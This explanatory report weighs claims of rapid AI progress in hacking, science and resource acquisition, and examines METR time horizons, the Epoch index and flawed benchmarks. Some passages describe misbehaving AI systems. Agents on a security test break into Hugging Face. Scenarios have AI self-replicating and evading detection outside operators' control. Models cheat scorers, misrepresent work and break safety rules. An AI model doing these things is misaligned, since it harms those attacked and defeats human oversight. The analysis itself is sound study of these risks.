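# The evidence for rapid AI gains in hacking, scientific research and resource acquisition

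## The three claims and what would count as evidence for them

The large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT began as systems for answering questions. By 2026 companies were also using them to write programs, look for security flaws in software and carry out pieces of research. In 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds; they now complete tasks that take an expert hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Some forecasters and AI developers draw three conclusions from this growth. They expect AI systems to become able to break into almost any computer system, to transform whole fields of science, and to obtain money and computing power for themselves.

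Each of the three claims has a weak version and a strong version, and people can easily present evidence for the weak one as if it supported the strong one.

### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the hacking claim is that AI makes it easy to compromise many poorly defended systems. An attacker who only wants quantity can try a million machines and skip any they can't break into. The ones they compromise will mostly be servers that nobody has updated and cameras that still have their factory passwords. The strong version is that AI can compromise any target the attacker picks in advance, even a bank or a military network whose security staff expect an attack. In that case, the attacker can't move on to an easier target. A hundred thousand hijacked cameras would be poor evidence for the strong version, because they were all easy targets.

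For science, the weak version is that AI speeds up some research tasks, such as writing analysis code, searching the literature or proving a step in a theorem. The strong version is that AI lets a field make decades of progress in a few years. Speeding up individual tasks a lot would not necessarily speed up the whole field a lot, because experiments and clinical trials may limit its pace.

The weak claim about resources is that an AI system can earn or steal something while people supervise it. An agent that does paid freelance work through an account its owner opened would meet that standard. The strong claim is that an AI system can keep increasing its resources without human control. It would have to pay for or steal the computing power it runs on, replace what it loses to shutdowns, and still acquire more, month after month, while its victims, cloud companies and the police try to stop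 it. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help, is part of this, but a single successful copy would not show that the growth would last.

### Who makes the claims

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect superhuman AI to have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Their month-by-month scenario about a fictional AI company, *AI 2027*, includes something close to all three claims. The training that teaches the company's model to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker. In the January 2027 chapter, the safety team finds that a later model, if it escaped, could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. *AI 2027* leaves open how well the model would manage after the first weeks, which is where the strong claim about resources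 begins. In a note added in November 2025, the writers said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Hacking comes early in the AI 2027 scenario. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI systems were already improving especially fast at coding.

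The best-known version of the science claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biologists' progress into 5 to 10 years, in a passage quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. Pairing 50 years with 5, or 100 with 10, gives a tenfold rate of progress, and the full range is five to twenty times. The 5 to 10 years begin only "after powerful AI is developed", according to a longer extract in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was possibly one to two years away and possibly much further, so nobody can yet judge whether the 2024 forecast was right.

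*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is more specific about dates. Writing in September 2026, Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or by 2031 to 2036. His forecast about hacking covers a much shorter period. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with equally bad aims could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

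Botnets mostly grow by collecting badly protected machines, so a very large one would need the weak version of the hacking claim at enormous scale, not the ability to enter any chosen target. The word "persistent" brings the forecast close to the strong version of the resource claim. The possibility that nobody could clear the network out again is therefore more alarming than the skill of each break-in.

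Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and years of advances arrive within months or less. They think this could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, could turn a state's modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one, and might produce AI systems that persist outside their operators' computers in networks that are hard to contain. They treat these strong versions of the three claims as possibilities that deserve preparation. They also grant that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, and that defenders in largely digital domains might keep pace with attackers.

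Several of these people work for companies that sell AI, so a reader may reasonably give their warnings less weight. The warnings still deserve some weight, because other co-authors have no such tie and saying that one's own product may become uncontrollable is unlikely to help sell it. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September proposal. They endorsed the call to slow down, which a person can support without accepting the forecast of 6 to 12 months.

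### The case for slower change

The fullest statement of the opposing view is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects that took decades to unfold. They argue that a new method must be turned into a usable product, which people must then adopt, before organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step can only go so fast, and a better method does not by itself speed up the later ones. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect defenders to use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

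Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all three weak claims but dispute the strong ones. Their argument that adoption is slow is strongest for science, where a discovery has to pass through laboratories, trials and regulators before it cures anyone. It is less reassuring about hacking and theft. Criminals can adopt new tools without a procurement process, while a hospital may take a year to replace old software, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may help attackers. How much it helps them depends on whether the organisations that matter most are also slow, and on how much protection those organisations can get from a few large software suppliers that move faster.

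The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or level off, continue at about its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. This is consistent with Bengio's name also being on the other document, which examines the fast end of that range.

### How the systems work and what they learn best

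A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. By itself, it takes in text or images and produces a response. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

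Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. What a test measures also depends on safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will help with. A hacking test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while the same test with them on comes closer to measuring what an ordinary customer could get from it.

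Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. After a great many rounds, the model has learned methods that no person demonstrated. The weak point is the checker, which must be fast, inexpensive to run and right nearly every time.

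Verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, meet that requirement. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether an agent in a hacking exercise has retrieved a secret file from the target machine. Chan and colleagues link recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of feedback, and expect fields such as biology to rely more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. For example, a developer cannot run a million attempts at a task if each one requires growing cells for three weeks.

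Training of this sort also rewards any output that passes the checker, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the failings of current systems.

AI will therefore probably improve at different speeds in the three areas. Hacking is close to ideal for reinforcement learning, at least when the goal is to break into a practice machine. In science, proofs and programs are also well suited to it, but most of medicine is not. Acquiring resources is a mixed case, because a bank balance is easy to check but can take months to change, and it depends on other people who may notice what is going on.

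### What a doubling time means

Researchers often express the pace of AI progress as a doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity doubles. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting *t* to 12 gives the growth in one year:

yearly factor = 2^(12/*d*)

A doubling time of 7 months gives a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and a doubling time of 4 months gives 2^3, or 8.

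| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |

Small differences in the estimated doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts of AI capability. The quantity that doubles is often the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Chan and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which the time horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. If a model starts with a horizon of one hour, after two years it would reach about one and a half working days at the slower rate and more than six working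 weeks at the faster rate. Chan and colleagues extend the faster rate to mid-2028, when the horizon would reach projects of several months, but they call such extrapolations tentative.

The formula assumes that the growth rate will hold. It also describes only the quantity being measured, so a tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in usefulness or danger.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

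The evidence for the three claims ranges from test scores to real-world effects. When studies are equally careful, measurements closer to the claim are stronger evidence. But a well-run benchmark is better evidence than a company's unverified report of a real-world success.

**Benchmark scores** are cheap to run, repeatable, and useful for comparing a model with other models or with last year's. They show that a model can do certain types of task under set conditions, but not that it will do the messier job those tasks represent. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't lead to real productivity gains. Test makers also favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, so scores probably overstate how well models do other work. A low score may understate a model's ability, because a better harness might have raised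 it.

**Simulated environments** require an agent to carry out a chain of actions. The usual example in hacking is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks, where an agent may have to find a way in, steal a password and move from machine to machine. Success shows that the agent can plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. But the designers normally make sure that a route to the goal exists, and many ranges have nobody defending them. The strong hacking claim is about systems that may have no easy route to the goal and that somebody is monitoring.

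**Controlled trials with people** measure uplift, the gain in a person's or organisation's output that comes from using AI. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare the results. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference to the AI rather than to more motivated or skilled participants. These trials cannot show what an AI system would do alone. They are also slow, so the models may be out of date by the time the results appear.

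**Results in the field** show that something is possible. The break-in at Hugging Face happened to a real company, so it cannot be dismissed as a product of artificial test conditions. But a single case does not show how often such attacks succeed, because people hear about the one that worked and seldom learn how many failed, or how much a human contributed. The standard that the case met matters too. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, but they note that this was at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than in the main programme.

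**Measured effects on the world** are the most direct evidence for the strong claims. For science that would mean more working treatments per year across a field, and for hacking more successful intrusions or higher losses. It is hard to work out what would have happened without AI. METR attempted a measurement of this kind inside Anthropic, in a report that the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Few other studies can estimate AI's effect on the actual pace of a company's work, but this estimate still relies on benchmarks, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

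The best evidence for the strong claims about hacking and resource acquisition may never be available in advance. Nobody will authorize an AI system to attack a working bank, or release one to see whether it can outgrow every attempt to stop it. Judgements about these claims therefore have to rest on simulations, tests of the separate skills, and accidents. The claim about science is easier to judge, because a field that has made fifty years of progress in five will have produced treatments.

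## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Most forecasts about hacking, science and resource acquisition extrapolate from a general measure of AI progress. Forecasters mainly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon is much better known. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems, according to Transformer's essay *Against the METR graph*, which takes the opposite view.

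### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The original suite had 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228. Most are software jobs, such as writing a function to a specification or training a program to sort items into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure in full in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

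METR first measures how long each task takes a skilled person. It recruits software engineers and times their attempts, typically about four per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits quantities that vary by ratios. If one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

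METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Leaving out failed attempts also makes its task lengths too short, because someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than someone who finished in three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR acknowledges this bias.

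Next, METR runs AI agents on the same tasks, several times each, with the same instructions and scorer. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours. The time the agent takes does not count, and it might finish one of these tasks in twenty minutes. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat runs in which an agent passes the scorer by cheating. The same model can get three different horizons depending on whether the evaluator counts these runs as successes, counts them as failures or excludes them.

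METR then fits a curve to the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR models the decline with a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. One way to write the curve is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, p(*t*) is the model's chance of completing it, and *k* controls how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Statisticians usually write the same curve as a straight line for the log-odds:

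ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The two forms match when *h* = 2^(α/β) and *k* = β/ln 2. METR fits α and β separately for each model. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that many variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. They point out that METR estimates each horizon without using release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the method.

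### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, so it also matters what length of task a model can complete reliably. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

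Those two numbers determine the curve. At 80% success the term (*t*/*h*)^*k* must equal 0.25, because 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8. So (27/289)^*k* = 0.25, which gives

*k* = ln(0.25) / ln(27/289) ≈ 0.58

The task length at which a model is predicted to succeed at rate *q* is *h* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/*k*). For Opus 4.5, this gives about 7 minutes at 90%, about 7 seconds at 99%, and about 52 hours at 20%.

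The figures for 90% and 99% are extrapolations, and nobody should quote them as measurements. A suite of 170 tasks with widely varying lengths has too few tasks of any one length to tell a 99% success rate from a 97% one. The answer also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both produced much the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. But two curves that agree at 50% can be far apart at 99%, as they are for a model with a horizon of 289 minutes:

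| Success rate | Logistic curve, *k* = 0.58 | Exponential curve, p = 2^(−*t*/*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The 80% figure is also uncertain. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that its curve has only two parameters, too few to fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately. If a new model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and The Decoder concluded that the model was mainly better at long tasks. Some of that pattern may come from the curve. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons,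 while for Opus 4.5 the gap is nearly elevenfold. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

A model with a 50% horizon of five hours can complete some five-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, each by one model on one task. If each run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. This consistency is more useful than even odds on every task would be, provided that users can learn which tasks the model reliably completes. It also helps attackers, who can build a plan around the steps that an agent reliably completes.

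The pattern limits what anyone can infer about very long jobs. Success could decline gently because an agent that survives the early steps becomes less likely to fail, or because long tasks are a mixture of ones it can do and ones it can't. The curve therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent risks a mistake in every minute of work, although people sometimes read it that way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalysed METR's individual runs, argues that the horizon curves cannot separate the two explanations, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to do so.

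People also fail more often at longer tasks, and METR's fixed success rates do not account for this. If only half of skilled engineers could finish a 40-hour task, a model that succeeded half the time would already match them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares models with people at each task length, and argues that METR's fixed rates probably understate the speed of progress. A horizon defined this way can reach absurd values, like the one in the title, when a model's success curve comes close to the human one. The writer does not treat that number as a forecast and concedes that the human timings are too weak to support one. The point about human failure is still fair, and it would make the gap between models and people smaller than an 80% or 99% standard suggests.

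### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for leading models up to February 2026. The following series adds Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's report, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
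| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (original suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

METR's original doubling time of about seven months covers the years 2019 to 2025. With the enlarged suite, METR (2026) found doubling times of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Other readings of the same data put recent growth a little slower than the 89-day rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new version, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. *METR’s data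 can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. From o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Starting with o1 supports the argument for a recent acceleration but relies on a shorter record.

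The end point is even less certain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months if the true value were at the bottom of that range, and about two months if it were at the top. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's trend line is steadier than this comparison of two models because it uses many, but the newest models, which matter most for detecting an acceleration, have the widest intervals.

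The estimates are noisy because there are too few hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and a model that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon of ten hours or fifty. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for late-2025 models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then neared the new suite's limit within months. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the longest tasks are more likely than shorter ones to have guessed rather than measured lengths.

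In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace, so it barely changes the trend. METR treated the episode as a sign that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models solve more of the suite.

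The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself. If METR had overstated every model's horizon by a factor of ten, the doubling time would not change, and models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later. That is about 13 months at a four-month pace and 23 months at a seven-month pace. Only an error that grows over time would distort the pace, and METR's data could contain one. For example, if experts tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the newest models will appear to have improved faster than they did.

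These measurements don't establish which curve a forecaster should extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models matched the past about equally well, with nearly identical accuracy in their predicted success rates, but disagreed strongly about the future. Extending the line by six months relies mostly on data, but by three years the forecast depends mostly on a choice of growth model that the data cannot support or rule out.

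METR returned to the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). It tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and concluded that those abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Appendices cover estimating the difficulty of tasks, timing people on them, and running diagnostic checks on the horizon, which were the parts of the method that caused the most difficulty during 2026.

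### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Nguyen and Fithian argue that a tenfold increase on METR's chart does not always represent the same amount of progress, even though it always covers the same vertical distance. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, dropping the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in the suite was not much harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one.

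A slight improvement could therefore move a model across the whole flat stretch and make its horizon jump. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some new values fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

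To test whether their curve was better than METR's, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. Their statistical models scored better than METR's approach on all twelve measures they used, though some margins were small compared with the uncertainty. METR had said in January that a flexible curve like this would be preferable, and that it had kept the simpler one partly to make the method easy to understand. Its own earlier attempts at flexible curves had not predicted better, probably because it fitted a separate curve for each AI model, while Nguyen and Fithian used one shared curve for all of them.

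The result weakens a popular reading of the chart as a single steady climb since GPT-4. Most of the flat stretch falls between GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40 minutes, so that tenfold gain probably exaggerates the improvement. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours took place where human time tracks difficulty well, which suggests that the recent gains are, if anything, more substantial than earlier ones that look just as large on the chart. But few of METR's tasks are very long, so the relationship between human time and difficulty is least certain at the task lengths current models have reached.

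### Whether the trend extends beyond tidy software tasks

*Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often suggest AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, whereas METR's benchmark compares AI models with people on software engineering tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated each one on sixteen "messiness" factors, which are features of real work that might make a task harder for an agent. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in having automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. Its 2025 paper found that models did much worse on the messier tasks.

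METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already looked for similar trends on other benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, horizons were between 50 and more than 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. In visual computer use, where an agent works with the windows and buttons on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on the software and reasoning benchmarks but were growing at similar rates. If the doubling time is four months, that gap is a lag of about two years. Horizons in self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

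In a reply on Transformer, the essay's writer argued that the other benchmarks provide little independent support because they share METR's weaknesses. Annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them.

Guessed task times would mostly affect the level of the horizons, and they cannot create a trend as long as the guesses are equally bad for old and new models. Training aimed at the benchmarks is a more serious problem, because companies may do more of it each year, which would make scores rise faster than general ability. The slow progress in self-driving is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that some domains are harder for AI. In either case, METR's figures do not support a single doubling time for everything AI does.

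In some domains, human time may be the wrong measure of how hard a task is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, sorted its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. AI agents found 76.3% of the tasks over two hours hard, but also 44.4% of those under half an hour, because they struggled to read and operate the screen. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the link is weak, a model's time horizon can change a lot without a large change in what the model can do.

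Data from inside companies add to the doubts about METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well below what the chart's time horizons would suggest. This kind of gap is Naam's main argument against the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though he credits METR with working to improve its benchmarks.

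The objection about tidy tasks is weaker for hacking than for office work. Breaking into a practice machine is a tidy software task, so METR's trend may be a fair guide to how fast the component skills of hacking are growing. It is a poorer guide to progress in laboratory science, or in earning money, which depends on other people agreeing to pay.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

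Any single benchmark eventually saturates. The ECI is meant to get around this by linking many benchmarks with item-response theory, the statistical methods examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. METR's time horizon uses the same theory, as Nguyen and Fithian explain. Unlike METR, which ties its scale to how long tasks take people, Epoch does not tie the ECI to anything outside the benchmarks. Epoch can therefore include tests that nobody has timed people on, but its scores have no everyday meaning.

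In the usual form of the method, each model *m* has one ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. This works even when many scores are missing. Suppose one model took only an old, easy benchmark and another took only a new, hard one. If a third model took both, its two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, which makes it possible to place all three models on one scale.

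Epoch's published scores for the leading model rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score grew by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

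Epoch dates the faster rise from about April 2024. It estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT reported both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that progress sped up again after the summer of 2025.

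The ECI and the time horizon therefore both show progress speeding up at some point in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it would be if they measured different things. In an analysis of AI capabilities, Epoch AI found acceleration in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models take that test without external tools, and Epoch notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose results are harder to check.

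So the evidence for a faster pace since 2024 is good for programming and mathematics and thin elsewhere.

### Whether any scale of capability has equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since one degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the thermometer. A person needs one to call AI progress exponential, to say that it is slowing, or to describe a new model as a big leap, so the objection would apply even if the data were perfect. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a few extra points might reflect a trivial gain or a very important one.

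The same rise in a benchmark score can have very different practical effects. On a benchmark of software repairs, a rise from 90% to 95% could mean that the model has learned one more routine trick. It could also mean that the model makes half as many mistakes, so a company can stop checking every change by hand.

The ECI has this problem too. Its points are equal steps only if the logistic formula correctly describes how ability turns into scores. A different formula could rank the models in the same order but stretch one end of the scale, which would turn a steady 14 points a year into an accelerating or slowing curve. The time horizon has the same problem, even though minutes are a real unit. A model with a two-hour horizon is not twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon in any sense that would hold across tasks, and in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, equal multiples of time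 stood for unequal steps in difficulty. METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic also requires equal units.

Lewis seems right that statements about the speed of progress in capability itself, including most claims that it is accelerating or hitting a wall, are less precise than they sound. But many important questions do not need a scale with equal units. Whether an agent can get through a bank's defences is a question about a threshold, and so is when agents could complete month-long software projects. A forecaster can extend METR's trend to estimate when agents could complete such projects without claiming that each doubling is an equal gain in intelligence, though the estimate depends on the trend continuing and on METR's tasks resembling those projects. The question about the bank is harder because there is no agreed way to convert a time horizon into the ability to break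 into a defended network, and researchers have had to test that ability directly.

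## Why test scores and real work differ

Leading AI models can complete software tasks on METR's chart that take a person many hours. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed or needed help with more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Test scores differ from performance at work for several reasons. Most make the scores too high, but some make them too low, so a reader can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed percentage.

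### Tasks that a computer can mark

An automatic scorer usually checks only the final result, while an employer also cares how the agent reached it. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, measures both. Its designers used more than 10 million anonymised records of people using AI agents, and gave agents errands in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, which a scorer checking only the result would have missed.

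Software benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs each project's tests on the model's fix. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 note reporting that many fixes that pass these tests would not be merged into the project. A project's maintainers also want readable code that fits the rest of the program, and the tests don't check for either.

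### Faulty and leaked test items

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that companies had long used to compare their models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

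Faulty tests lower scores, and leaked problems raise them. When a problem has both flaws, a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good one. Gains near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Other widely used tests have similar faults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 2% of the questions in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K. Invalid questions may leave the ranking of models roughly intact if they affect every model equally, but they make a score of, say, 90% hard to interpret.

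### The same model in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

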